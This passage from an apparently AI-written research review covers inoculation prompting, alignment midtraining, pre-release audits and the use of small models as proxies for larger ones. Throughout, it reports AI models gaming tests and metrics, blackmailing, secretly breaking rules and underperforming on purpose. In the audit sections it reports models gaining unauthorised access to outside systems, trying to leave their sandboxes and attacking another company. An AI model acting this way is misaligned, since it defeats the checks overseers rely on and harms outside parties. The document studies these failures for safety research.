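The best wording may differ as well. Mallen notes in *Alex Mallen's Shortform* that general prompts worked well in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, while his fine-tuning experiments with Wichers needed specific ones. One possible reason is that in reinforcement learning, the model produces any cheating in response to the prompt. In fine-tuning, the examples of cheating weren't produced in response to the prompt, so the prompt has to describe them accurately.

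Other results from reinforcement learning are mixed. Africa and Holmes cite a 2026 study by Wong and colleagues in which inoculation protected only partly against reward hacking. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models with 7 and 8 billion weights cheated nearly 100% of the time with the training prompt and almost never without it. This difference could mean that inoculation worked very well, but it would also appear if the models had simply tied whatever they learned to the prompt.

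### Irrelevant prompts as a control

In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke raise an objection that applies to inoculation experiments in general. If every training example starts with the same sentence, the model may learn to behave as trained only when that sentence is present, regardless of what the sentence says. Tests without the sentence would then show less of both the unwanted behaviour and the behaviour the developer wanted.

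A follow-up study repeated seven experiments from the October papers with irrelevant prompts, such as a fact about the rotation of Venus or the persona of a perfume designer. One experiment trained a Qwen2.5 model on about 10,000 answers that combined two traits, such as French and playfulness. Irrelevant prompts suppressed some traits partly or completely. In the insecure code experiment, one irrelevant prompt clearly reduced emergent misalignment. In the experiment with Spanish and capital letters, however, irrelevant prompts made both traits generalise more strongly.

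Riché and Warncke also replaced the fixed inoculation prompt with thousands of rewordings, so the model couldn't rely on one exact sentence. In one experiment with paired traits, this restored the wanted trait and kept the unwanted one low. With insecure code, the fixed prompt's reduction in misalignment disappeared. They acknowledge that rewording might also interfere with genuine inoculation, so the loss doesn't show how much of the protection came from the model's reliance on the exact sentence.

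A prompt that asks for exactly what the data teaches may also leave the model with almost nothing to learn, as when a dataset consists of harmful medical advice and the prompt requests such advice. The model then stays well behaved because the training had little effect, and the developer gains nothing from the data.

Their experiments are limited to narrow fine-tuning of fairly small models, with one seed for each plotted point, so the suppression of any single trait could be due to chance. They couldn't reproduce the programming experiment properly, and their persuasion scores for the untrained model on the Reddit task were about four times those of Wichers and colleagues. They conclude that when the technique works well, it mostly affects the unwanted trait, and they don't claim that it is only an artefact. However, they can't say how much of the effect any fixed prompt would produce.

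The October papers had already included controls of this kind. For insecure code, Tan and colleagues wrote a placebo prompt that closely resembled an effective one but didn't mention errors in the code, and it gave no protection. Wichers and colleagues tried four unrelated instructions in the programming experiment, such as a ban on the language C#, and these did much worse than real inoculation prompts. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that, in three models with 6.9 billion weights, prompts that elicited the trait reduced misaligned answers more than placebo prompts did. A strong inoculation prompt reduced them from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%.

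In an online discussion, one reader gave another reply to the objection, arguing that if Tan and colleagues' models had merely tied everything to the prompt, they should have stopped writing insecure code once the prompt was gone. They kept writing it and lost only the broad misalignment. This is a good argument in the case of GPT-4.1, but in Riché and Warncke's experiment with insecure code, the fixed prompt suppressed both the insecure code and the broad misalignment. The balance between the two effects therefore probably depends on the model and the setup.

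Placebo training can help, but a fixed prompt that hides everything the model learned does not, because the developer loses the wanted behaviour along with the unwanted one. Researchers therefore need to measure both behaviours under every prompt.

### A default prompt in the baseline

A control can also contain an unintended fixed prompt. In 2026 a researcher used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to try to build a model organism like those of Dubiński and colleagues. The researcher trained one version on bad medical advice and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat, and trained the control only on the chat. Yet the control gave misaligned answers more often (4.65% against 3.28%).

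The cause was Qwen's chat template, which formats conversations for the model. When nobody supplies a system prompt, the template inserts "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. You are a helpful assistant." This text was therefore in all 10,000 training examples and in the test that the researcher had treated as a clean baseline. The researcher then compared this default prompt with the same prompt minus its first sentence.

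| Model | Misaligned, full default prompt | Misaligned, without the Qwen sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0% | 0% |
| Harmless chat, seed 0 | 4.99% | 2.08% |
| Harmless chat, seed 1 | 5.20% | 1.05% |
| Harmless chat, seed 2 | 5.36% | 1.68% |

The three seeds agree, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the effect is small and depends on how it is measured. The scoring excludes incoherent answers, which the full prompt made more common. Counting every answer reduces the gap for seed 0 from 2.9 to 1.7 points. Nearly all of the gap came from 18 practical questions the researcher wrote, while the eight standard questions about emergent misalignment showed almost none. The experiment also doesn't explain why training on harmless chat made the model misaligned at all. Some of the older replies in that dataset may have been harmful, or the training may have weakened Qwen's earlier safety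 training.

The same template could distort an inoculation pilot on Qwen without anyone noticing. If researchers train and test a baseline with no system prompt, the template inserts the same default prompt both times. The inoculated model is trained with one prompt and tested with another, so its behaviour, unlike the baseline's, has to carry over to a new context. Riché and Warncke found that this change of context can matter even without inoculation. Models trained with Qwen's default prompt showed noticeably less emergent misalignment when tested with "You are a helpful assistant" than models trained and tested with the same prompt.

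Researchers can find the hidden text by printing the exact input after the template formats it. For a fair comparison, they would then train separate models with an ordinary prompt, an irrelevant prompt and an inoculation prompt, and test them all with a prompt that none of them saw in training.

### Tests on larger models in 2026

*Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, including Riché and Tan, 2026) describes stratified inoculation, which aims to keep wanted behaviour from becoming tied to the inoculation prompt. A small set of clean examples, which show only the wanted behaviour, get varied ordinary prompts, while all other examples get the inoculation prompt. The clean examples were 5% of the original data but were repeated until they made up a quarter of the training data.

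Across six combinations of models (7 to 70 billion parameters) and traits, with three seeds each, stratified inoculation preserved more of the wanted behaviour on average than ordinary inoculation, and the unwanted behaviour appeared less often under unrelated prompts. The most useful control repeated the same clean examples equally often but added the inoculation prompt to all of them. It did better than ordinary inoculation but worse than the stratified version, so part of the improvement came from repeating clean examples and part from the prompts attached to them.

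Africa and Holmes applied stratified inoculation to models several times larger than those of Wichers and colleagues, including three of the 2025 tasks.

| Unwanted behaviour | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-4-31B | OLMo-3.1-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coding test answers (%) | 96.3 → 4.9 | 98.5 → 5.3 | 87.1 → 5.7 |
| Gaming a stated metric (0–100) | 78.4 → 16.9 | 80.7 → 17.7 | 44.2 → 31.3 |
| Agreeing with wrong answers (%) | 29.8 → 17.7 | not tested | 14.9 → 14.7 |
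| Harassment (0–100) | 24.7 → 18.2 | 22.8 → 19.5 | 8.8 → 20.3 |

(Each cell gives the result without inoculation and then with it, averaged over three seeds. Training did not make Gemma sycophantic.)

Inoculation still protected very well against hard-coding at this size, although the clean examples may explain part of the effect. The results for sycophancy and harassment are much weaker, and on OLMo, inoculation was followed by more harassment. The OLMo result is hard to interpret because training on the Reddit data ruined the persuasiveness of every model's replies. Still, a laboratory that had seen only the successful pilots of 2025 would have expected better results for both sycophancy and harassment.

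The test used in the early sycophancy experiments may have made inoculation prompting look more effective than it was. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* describes a rebuilt version of the mathematics task that prevents shortcuts. On this version, inoculated models rarely both rejected the user's false claim and gave the correct answer. A model can get a good sycophancy score just by no longer praising wrong answers, without being any more useful to the user.

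Africa and Holmes also replaced the inoculation prompt with a new token that users can't type. They first trained the token to stand for the unwanted behaviour, and later removed it from the finished model. Their control was a token that started as a copy of the word "thing" and received no such training. Typing something that looked like the control token could bring the unwanted behaviour back, so the model had tied the behaviour to a label with no relevant meaning. This fits Riché and Warncke's explanation, though half of the training examples showed the model behaving well without the label.

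### What success in production says about the explanation

Anthropic's result shows that inoculation can greatly reduce broad misalignment in a production system, but it doesn't establish why. Besides the explanations of Tan and colleagues and of Riché and Warncke, there is one from MacDiarmid and colleagues. They suggest that pretraining has taught the model to associate cheating with being a bad character. If the prompt permits cheating, the model can learn to cheat without also learning to be bad. All three explanations predict less misalignment without the prompt, which is what Anthropic measured. They differ on other tests:

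| Explanation | Irrelevant fixed prompt | Inoculation prompt restored after training |
|---|---|---|
| The model has less to learn | Little protection | The model misbehaves about as readily as it did under the prompt before training |
| The model ties what it learns to the prompt | Similar protection | The trained behaviour returns, with any broad misalignment |
| Permission separates cheating from bad character | Little protection | Cheating returns, but broad misalignment stays low |

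The results don't clearly favour one explanation. The placebo prompt's failure on GPT-4.1 is evidence against the view that any fixed prompt would work. Wichers and colleagues checked six models and found that inoculation didn't make four of them more likely to misbehave on request. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that some of the protection persists when the prompt is present.

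Other results suggest that the unwanted behavior stays strongly tied to the inoculation prompt. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset that included 90 answers matching the biography of Adolf Hitler. Without inoculation, the model said its name was Hitler 31% of the time. Seven of ten models trained with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" did so at most 1% of the time. But when the prompt was present again, the rate was close to 100%, and even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters often triggered the persona. The tests with restored prompts excluded one of the ten models, which inoculation had not protected at all.

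Permission doesn't seem to be necessary either. Africa and Holmes describe a method by Riché and colleagues that replaces the prompt with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that produces the unwanted behaviour during training. The model isn't told that cheating is allowed. In Africa and Holmes's own test, the adapter still made the misbehaviour harder to trigger on two of three models, but it also erased the wanted behaviour.

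What a laboratory should do next depends on which explanation is correct. If permission is what matters, developers should write an accurate and convincing account of why cheating is acceptable during training. If the model ties its behaviour to the prompt, they should add clean examples under varied prompts and test the finished model with text that resembles the training prompt. A coding agent used by customers may well encounter such text in a comment about tests or grading, and testing under ordinary prompts would not show how it reacts.

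## Alignment midtraining and pre-release audits under more realistic conditions

Researchers test a technique in one set of situations, but the finished model works in another. Statisticians call this difference distribution shift, and it is a common reason why a real pilot effect shrinks in use. A coding agent that comes across text resembling its training prompt is one example. For language models, distribution shift has four main parts.

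| What differs | Typical pilot | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Written by the researchers, often much like the training examples | Whatever users and other software supply |
| Length and tools | One short answer, no tools | Hundreds or thousands of actions with real software |
| Later training | None, or a short stage | Long reinforcement learning on other tasks |
| Signs of a test | Often obvious | Usually none, or misleading ones |

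A model's suspicion that it is being tested can distort a result in either direction. The model may behave better than it otherwise would, or it may take harmful actions because it thinks nobody can get hurt.

### Training on documents about well-behaved AI

Alignment midtraining adds text about how AI systems behave to midtraining, the stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. Ordinary web text contains many stories and articles about AI that deceives people or seizes power. A model that has learned to expect this behavior from AI may behave the same way when a prompt tells it that it is an AI assistant.

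In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on models with 6.9 billion weights. They trained each model from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. In two of the four versions, they added invented news articles, research papers and stories about AI systems facing a difficult choice. These made up about 1% of the text in both stages.

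The test had 4,174 short scenarios, each offering a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action. For 2,671 of the scenarios, the added documents described an AI in a similar situation. The researchers wrote no documents for the other 1,503.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, scenarios with matching documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
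| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The version with documents about misaligned AI is a good control. Its documents cover the same scenarios in about the same quantity and differ mainly in what the AI decides to do, so extra text about AI can't explain the 42-point gap between the last two rows.

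Tice and colleagues then fine-tuned all four models on ordinary conversations and on pairs of better and worse answers, including some safety examples. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model that had read about aligned AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. But the model that had read about misaligned AI now also did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Some of the benefit after fine-tuning may therefore come from reading about such dilemmas at all, rather than from reading about AI that behaves well in them.

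Each training run took about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours, so every version had only one seed. The reported error margins cover eight ways of wording and ordering the questions, but not variation between training runs. The scenarios without matching documents are also more similar to those with matching documents than they seem, since the same AI model wrote both sets in the same two-option format. In every scenario, the model being tested only had to choose an option.

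### OpenAI's retest on a reasoning model

OpenAI's March 2026 paper *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a retest with a larger model, more demanding later training and a wider range of tests.

| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.9 billion weights | About the size of o4-mini, a commercial reasoning model |
| Documents about AI behaviour | About 5.5 billion tokens in the main version, mixed with other text | About 340 million tokens, with no other text |
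| Later training | Conversations and preference pairs, some about safety | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training |
| Tests | Two-option scenarios | The same scenarios, seven chat tests and two sets of agentic tests |

OpenAI trained one model on the aligned documents and one on the misaligned documents, and gave a third no extra midtraining. On the original scenarios, the three models ranked in the expected order, but the differences between them were smaller than in the first study. The differences were even smaller on the scenarios without matching documents.

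The seven chat tests included attempts to provoke deception, blackmail and the removal of safety checks. On five of them, the models trained on aligned documents scored about the same as those trained on misaligned documents. The aligned documents gave better results on blackmail, and the misaligned documents gave better results on a test of concern for people's long-term wellbeing.

Both of these models scored at least as well as the third on every chat test. If OpenAI had compared only the aligned documents with no documents, the aligned documents would have looked like a modest success. The model trained on misaligned documents showed that most of this gain didn't depend on how the AI in the documents behaved. OpenAI suggests that any documents about alignment may make the subject more prominent to the model.

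The agentic tests came closest to real work. One set tested for covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or underperforming on purpose. The other consisted of programming tasks with impossible requirements, which a model could pass only by cheating. The three models' average results on these tests didn't differ significantly. The model trained on aligned documents did best on two of the covert-action tests and worst on another.

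Further reinforcement learning changed scores on the chat and agentic tests more than either set of documents did. Scores on all the chat tests except blackmail improved as this training continued, even though it rewarded only mathematics, coding and reasoning.

The retest changed too many things at once to show why the differences on the original scenarios were smaller than in the first study. It is easier to interpret why the differences were smaller still on the agentic tests. OpenAI ran all the tests on the same three finished models, so model size and later training were constant, and the kind of test must account for the decline. OpenAI acknowledges that training on more documents might still have had more effect on the agentic tests. It also didn't check whether the models recognised that they were being tested.

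### Later training that contradicts the documents

In a third study, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) examined how later training affects what models have learned from the documents. They used models of up to 110 billion parameters and an invented game in which the model assigns ships to trade routes. They trained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit, and a placebo group on the same number of tokens of unrelated text.

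The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time if it had read about the charter. Replacing 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones in which profit took priority over the charter reduced this to 13%. The reverse experiment reduced profit-seeking from 92% to 46%.

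This result is less strange than the 2% figure makes it seem, because the other 98% of the examples gave the model no information about which motive should take priority. All the relevant evidence in fine-tuning therefore favoured profit. But commercial training can easily contain such evidence, for example when a faulty scoring program rewards a shortcut.

The two charter models knew the rules about equally well and, in conversation, claimed about equally often to prefer them to profit. But one followed the rules 90% of the time and the other 13%. A pilot that relied on chat tests would have missed this difference.

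Baines and colleagues also replaced the fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on a model with 26 billion weights. The charter documents raised rule-following by 34 points with fine-tuning, but with reinforcement learning they raised it by only 8 points over the placebo when the model answered without reasoning first. A team that piloted the documents with fine-tuning, which is cheaper and easier to run, would have overestimated their value for a model trained by reinforcement learning.

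The documents helped with rules that fine-tuning left out. When the fine-tuning examples covered only five of the charter's seven rules, the largest model followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% after placebo documents. In a model with 27 billion weights, the increase was smaller, from 26% to 37%.

### A version that survived reinforcement learning

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report a much better result from Anthropic. They trained models on documents about the constitution (Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave) and on fictional stories about admirable AI. Training on a large set of these documents reduced the rate of blackmail in a fictional test from 65% to 19%. The improvements from such documents persisted through reinforcement learning.

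This conflicts with OpenAI's findings less than it seems to. Blackmail was the one chat test on which OpenAI's aligned documents clearly beat the misaligned ones. Anthropic also described a particular character that its later training reinforced, whereas OpenAI used general stories about AI and left out safety training. Baines and colleagues' results suggest that documents work best when later training supports them.

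However, the baseline that Kutasov and colleagues describe for their stories was a model trained without the documents. In OpenAI's retest, even documents about misaligned AI improved the blackmail score, so some of Anthropic's reduction could come from training on documents about AI, regardless of how the AI in them behaves. Training another model on equally well-written stories about badly behaved AI would show how much of the reduction does.

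The same work shows the risk of running a pilot whose training data closely resembles its test. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on invented dilemmas much like those in the evaluation, with carefully written answers, and its average rate of misconduct on three such tests fell from 22% to about 3%. Training on conversations in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma worked equally well with about a tenth of the data, and gave better results in a broader automated audit. The original tests alone would not have shown that broader improvement.

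### An effect that changes direction

Distribution shift can also reverse a result. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train 11 chat models, with 0.5 to 14 billion weights each, to satisfy simulated users. Half of these users liked answers that were bad for them, such as encouragement to drink. The paper measured how much more a model indulged that half than the other half.

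Larger models exploited vulnerable users less when playing a therapist (the correlation between model size and exploitation was −0.84), but more when acting as a general adviser (+0.81) or answering political questions (+0.72). A pilot that tested only the therapist role would have suggested that larger models need less protection, even though they needed more in the other two settings.

The effect of model size changed direction, although the paper's title attributes this to safety training. Eshuijs and colleagues compared models with and without safety training only in the therapist setting, where safety training protected the models. Nobody knows yet whether it would do harm in the other two settings.

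Several features of the setting mattered. Telling the general adviser that it was a therapist removed the positive correlation. Getting close to the original therapist's pattern also required stating the user's vulnerability openly and removing differences in writing style. Larger models apparently respond better to an explicit warning, but are also better at detecting from a user's tone that the user wants approval.

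More seeds wouldn't reveal such a reversal, and testing the models before reinforcement learning wouldn't have helped much either. Three models from one family began with no measurable exploitation in the therapist setting, but one of them ended up worse than the family's two smallest models.

### Why Anthropic's audits gave no warning

Before releasing a model, Anthropic audits it in simulated conversations and tasks, using an internal tool related to Petri. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents that it had not expected from these audits. Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

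Anthropic faulted the models for interpreting evidence in ways that justified continuing and for pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. It had seen milder forms of both behaviors before, but its audits had never included a security exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real.

The incidents were also far longer than an ordinary test conversation, with 10 to 34 hours of active work per run. Experiments on the most serious one suggest that length mattered. Claude Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when a reminder of the permitted targets was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns since the reminder. Fresh copies of the model, shown single pieces of evidence from the incident, judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly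 treated new evidence as coming from real systems about 1% of the time. A short test would have shown a model that obeyed limits and could recognise a real system.

The audits also contributed to a choice between two versions of Mythos 5 that Anthropic now considers a mistake. The first version was trained on early tasks that rewarded it for respecting boundaries, for instance by giving up when a task was impossible. The second was trained without those tasks and with a new penalty for unnecessary questions. The second version scored slightly worse on alignment, but the difference was within the usual variation between runs, and employees found it more usable. Anthropic released the second version.

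In this case, an insensitive test made a useful technique look unnecessary, whereas the usual problem with pilots is that the winning technique looks better than it is. In a later comparison, Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through reinforcement learning and trained it on a broader set of such tasks. On a scale of biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where lower is better, this copy averaged about 2.8 and the released model about 4.1. This supports the technique, although these were not the same tasks Anthropic had left out.

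### The evaluations Anthropic added

Anthropic has since made three simulated scenarios a standard part of its pre-release tests. The first is a security exercise whose only solution is forbidden. The second is other programming work that a model can't finish without testing or breaking the limits of its sandbox, the isolated environment it runs in. The third is a simplified version of an attack that OpenAI's agents carried out on the AI company Hugging Face in July.

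| Scenario and conduct counted | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security exercise: a severely harmful action | 82% | 31% | 33% | 27% |
| Other programming work: an attempt to leave the sandbox | 59% | 15% | 0% | 70% |
| Hugging Face scenario: the attack | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 82% rate suggests that the old audits missed this conduct because they lacked the right conditions, so more conversations of the same kind would probably not have found it. The zeros in the last row are also informative, because that scenario can detect a model that will attack. Anthropic ran it on a model it had deliberately trained to cheat for rewards, and that model carried out the attack in 38% of runs.

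The percentages probably overstate how often such conduct would occur in real use. The AI auditor tries to provoke it, and nobody knows how often real work presents an impossible task with unclear limits. In every run of the security exercise where the model took a severely harmful action, it had correctly described at least part of the situation as fake, so the test can't show what the model would do if it believed the situation was real.

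The first two scenarios also rank the models very differently. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst of its production models in all the replications, but its chart shows Sonnet 4.6 trying to leave the sandbox more often. Across the eight production models tested in both scenarios, the rank correlation is zero. Eight models are too few for a precise estimate, but a laboratory comparing training methods on only one of these scenarios could easily choose a different method than it would have using the other.

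Anthropic plans to add runs of thousands of turns, more impossible tasks and settings with several agents to its audits. It expects that other gaps remain, and doesn't rely on audits alone. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from August 2026, describes how the company extended its monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced agents.

### When a less realistic pilot is the better choice

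A more realistic pilot usually predicts better if a team is testing a single technique with an unlimited budget. But realism makes each run cost more, so a team with a fixed budget can try fewer candidates and seeds.

Suppose that a cheap pilot can test 150 candidates whose true effects correlate at only 0.5 with their effects in use. A realistic pilot raises the correlation to 0.9. As in the earlier shrinkage example, true effects have a standard deviation of 4 points, measurement error has one of 3.5, and the average candidate brings no gain. The expected gain in use from the winner is then

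correlation × 4 × [4 / √(4² + 3.5²)] × (average maximum of that many draws from a standard bell curve).

| Pilot | Candidates | Expected gain in use |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 150 | 4.0 points |
| Realistic, 5 times the cost per candidate | 30 | 5.5 points |
| Realistic, 17 times the cost | 9 | 4.0 points |
| Realistic, 50 times the cost | 3 | 2.3 points |

With these invented numbers, a more realistic pilot is worthwhile as long as it uses less than about 17 times the resources per candidate. The result depends heavily on the first correlation. If it were −0.5, choosing by the less realistic pilot would select a technique that makes the model 4 points worse in use, and testing more candidates would make the choice even worse.

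Testing several simple settings can therefore be more useful than testing one realistic setting. Eshuijs and colleagues used simple simulations in which a run took only 15 to 40 minutes on average, so they could train 11 models in three settings with three seeds each. They would have missed the reversal if they had used only one very realistic setting. Tice and colleagues trained whole models from scratch, which is closer to what a laboratory would do, but they had enough compute for only one seed per version. They also tried adding documents in a final billion tokens of training. After the later fine-tuning, this version chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when the documents had been present throughout. If compute is proportional to tokens, that final stage takes about 36 GPU-hours instead of 20,000, which would leave enough compute for many seeds and a placebo.

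Some kinds of realism are also easy to add. In one of OpenAI's chat tests, the model writes only the final reply in real ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed. Kutasov and colleagues added unneeded tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to training conversations, and the model behaved much better in agentic tests. Changes like these can go into the first round of a pilot, whereas tasks with thousands of turns are probably practical only for the last few candidates.

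## What small models predict, and what comparisons cost

The correlations of 0.5 and 0.9 in the last example were invented. Researchers have measured how well small models predict larger ones for a related decision, the choice of pretraining data. No comparable measurement seems to exist for alignment techniques. Making one would require scaling up the techniques that lost the pilot as well as those that won.

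### Ranking pretraining data on small models

Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, trained 1,050 language models on 25 datasets that differed in their sources and filtering. They used 14 model sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion weights, with three seeds for each combination of size and dataset. They scored each model by its average accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests. For each of the 300 pairs of datasets, they then checked whether the dataset that produced the better small model also produced the better model with 1 billion weights. Comparing models with 150 million weights identified the better dataset in about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

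Each model trained on 100 tokens per weight, so the compute for a run grows with the square of the model's size. A run with 150 million weights takes about 2% of the compute of a run with 1 billion. The whole project took about 820,000 hours on H100 GPUs.

If the scores at both sizes follow bell curves, the share of pairs ranked correctly depends only on the correlation ρ between them:

share ranked correctly = ½ + arcsin(ρ) / π.

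Ranking 80% of pairs correctly corresponds to a correlation of 0.81 between small-model and large-model scores. At this correlation, small models would correctly rank 97% of pairs whose large-model scores are two standard deviations apart, but only 69% of pairs half a standard deviation apart. The finalists in a pilot are usually close together, so even with this high correlation, the chance of choosing correctly between them can be much lower than 80%.

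How well small models predicted rankings also depended heavily on the test. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, they gave useful rankings with about a hundred-thousandth of the compute of a full run. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the only predictors that did better than chance were partly trained versions of the 1-billion-parameter models themselves.

Programming tests were too hard for the small models, so their accuracy was almost useless for telling which dataset was better. Magnusson and colleagues then measured the probability the small models assigned to the correct solution. This ranked the datasets correctly about 80% of the time, but the same change didn't help on two mathematics tests. An alignment pilot could similarly measure the probability of a misaligned answer instead of counting how often one appears. It would need a control model given harmless training,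 because in Nadaf's experiments such training raised a measure of this kind almost as much as harmful training did.

Ranking datasets at one model size can't predict that one will overtake another as models grow, so Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of extrapolating from several sizes. None was more accurate than the single-size ranking for the same compute. The trends often crossed, though it was hard to tell real crossings from noise. For some datasets, the standard deviation between seeds was as high as 2 points even at 1 billion weights, so noise in the final ranking probably explains some of the 20% of predictions that were wrong.

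### Why alignment methods may be harder to rank

The models in this experiment differed in size but shared one training recipe and one set of tests. An alignment method changes an existing model and may depend on an ability that only some models have. For instance, Burns and colleagues' reward for confident predictions would have ranked below plain training if the two had been compared on small student models.

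A model with 1 billion weights is only about seven times the size of one with 150 million, and it is smaller than nearly all the target models in the August 2026 search for alignment fixes. A laboratory that goes from a pilot on a model with 4 billion weights to a production model makes a much bigger jump in size, and the two models often differ in developer, data and later training too.

Rankings were most reliable when the differences between datasets were large compared with the variation between seeds. Candidates in an automated search can be very similar, as the sycophancy methods were, and their ranking then depends mostly on luck at any model size.

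The August search reran only the chosen methods on larger models, so nobody knows whether some of the rejected methods would have done better there.

A proper test would be practical for fine-tuning. Training 25 methods with three seeds each, at that search's budget of 30 minutes per run, would take 37.5 GPU-hours on a model with 2 billion weights. If training time grows in proportion to model size, the same runs on a model with 70 billion weights would take about 1,300 GPU-hours, excluding scoring and any adjustment of settings. This is less than 1% of what the pretraining study used.

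### The case for small copies of large models

Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), who work at the AI company Martian, are much more optimistic about small models. In *Position*, they propose that regulators require developers of the most advanced models to publish a small "analog model" for each one. The analog would have 0.5 to 5% as many weights as the original, train on the same data, and learn to imitate the original's outputs. Outside researchers could then develop safety techniques on the analog for the developer to use on the original.

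The main evidence comes from steering vectors. Oozeer and colleagues used a vector to stop a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model from responding to a backdoor trigger, then used a small network to translate that vector for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The backdoor rate in both larger models fell from about 100% to below 5%, within two percentage points of the result with vectors made for those models. Lee and colleagues moved seven steering vectors from Llama models with 1 or 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion, where they worked about as well as vectors made for that model. Each study cost less than $80 in GPU time.

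If most techniques kept nearly their full effect in this way, a ranking on small models would mostly hold on large ones. But in these experiments the smaller model always had at least an eighth as many weights as the larger one, while an analog would have at most a twentieth as many. The translation also needs data from inside both models, so outside researchers would depend on the developer's help. And success with steering gives little reason to expect the same of reinforcement learning or of methods that depend on a model's own judgement.

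The proposal would still remove one serious obstacle, because an analog would at least come from the same developer and the same data as the large model. A pilot on an unrelated small model can mislead even when size makes no difference. For example, random rewards improved Qwen models but mostly failed on others.

Upadhyay and colleagues estimate the direct cost of an analog with 8 billion weights at $92,759, about 0.1% of the cost of training the original. This looks too low, because it includes only 5,700 GPU-hours for training from scratch. Tice and colleagues needed about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours to train a model with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. At that rate, 5,700 GPU-hours would train the analog on about 135 billion tokens. If the original was trained on 10 trillion tokens, training the analog on the same data would take about 420,000 GPU-hours. That would cost about $5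 million at the paper's prices, or over 5% of the original's training cost. Training the analog to imitate the original's outputs might replace part of this training, but Upadhyay and colleagues budget for that separately.

### Editing one attention head in larger models

A language model passes information between tokens through hundreds or thousands of units called attention heads. Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, looked for the heads that help a model go from recognising a sensitive request to refusing it. One method weakens the part of a head's activity associated with sensitive requests. Another, called interchange, swaps the head's entire activity between a sensitive prompt and a similar harmless one. Both methods base a head's score on the probability the model then assigns to an ordinary answer.

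Frank applied the same procedure to four pairs of models, each pairing a smaller and a larger model of the same generation. In every pair, the strongest effect of weakening a single head was smaller in the larger model. Interchange remained informative at every size, up to 72 billion weights. A team that compared the two methods only on small models could therefore misjudge how useful each would be on a large one.

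A likely reason is that larger models spread refusal over more attention heads. Even the fairly small Phi-4-mini, which initially refused all 33 harmful requests, still refused 32 after an intervention on one important head. Intervening on ten heads in different layers reduced this to 8.

These results don't contradict the evidence on steering vectors, which change the activations of a whole layer instead of one head. However, Frank also reports that in an earlier study of models from several developers, directions failed to transfer between models. The comparison of the four pairs is also limited because it covers only heads selected by one procedure and measures the probability of a given text, which may change even if the model refuses just as often.

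### How many runs a comparison takes

To compare a technique with a placebo, researchers train several models with each and compare the averages. Each group of models is called an arm. A standard formula gives the number of runs that each arm needs:

runs per arm = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d².

Here s is the standard deviation between runs that differ only in their seed, and d is the smallest difference worth detecting. The 1.96 keeps the rate of false alarms at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of size d. With s = 3 points, a difference of 5 points takes

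2 × 7.84 × 9 / 25 = 5.6,

or 6 runs per arm.

| Difference to detect | Runs per arm (s = 3 points) |
|---|---|
| 12 points | 1 |
| 7 points | 3 |
| 5 points | 6 |
| 3 points | 16 |
| 2 points | 36 |
| 1 point | 142 |

The first row applies only if researchers already know s, since they can't estimate it from one run. If they estimate s from only a few runs, each arm needs about one more run than the formula gives.

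A short test makes s larger. If each run answers its own set of 200 items, with a standard error of 3.5 points, the combined standard deviation is 4.6 points, and the number of runs needed per arm rises from 6 to 14. Adding test items usually takes less compute than training eight more models per arm.

A comparison that is easy to run on a small model can be infeasible on a large one. Detecting a difference of 2 points takes 72 runs, which is 36 GPU-hours if each run lasts 30 minutes on one GPU. If each run took 20,000 GPU-hours, like those of Tice and colleagues, the total would be 1.44 million GPU-hours. Large runs can therefore confirm only large effects, so small differences between techniques have to be measured in small pilots.

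### Sharing one control among several methods

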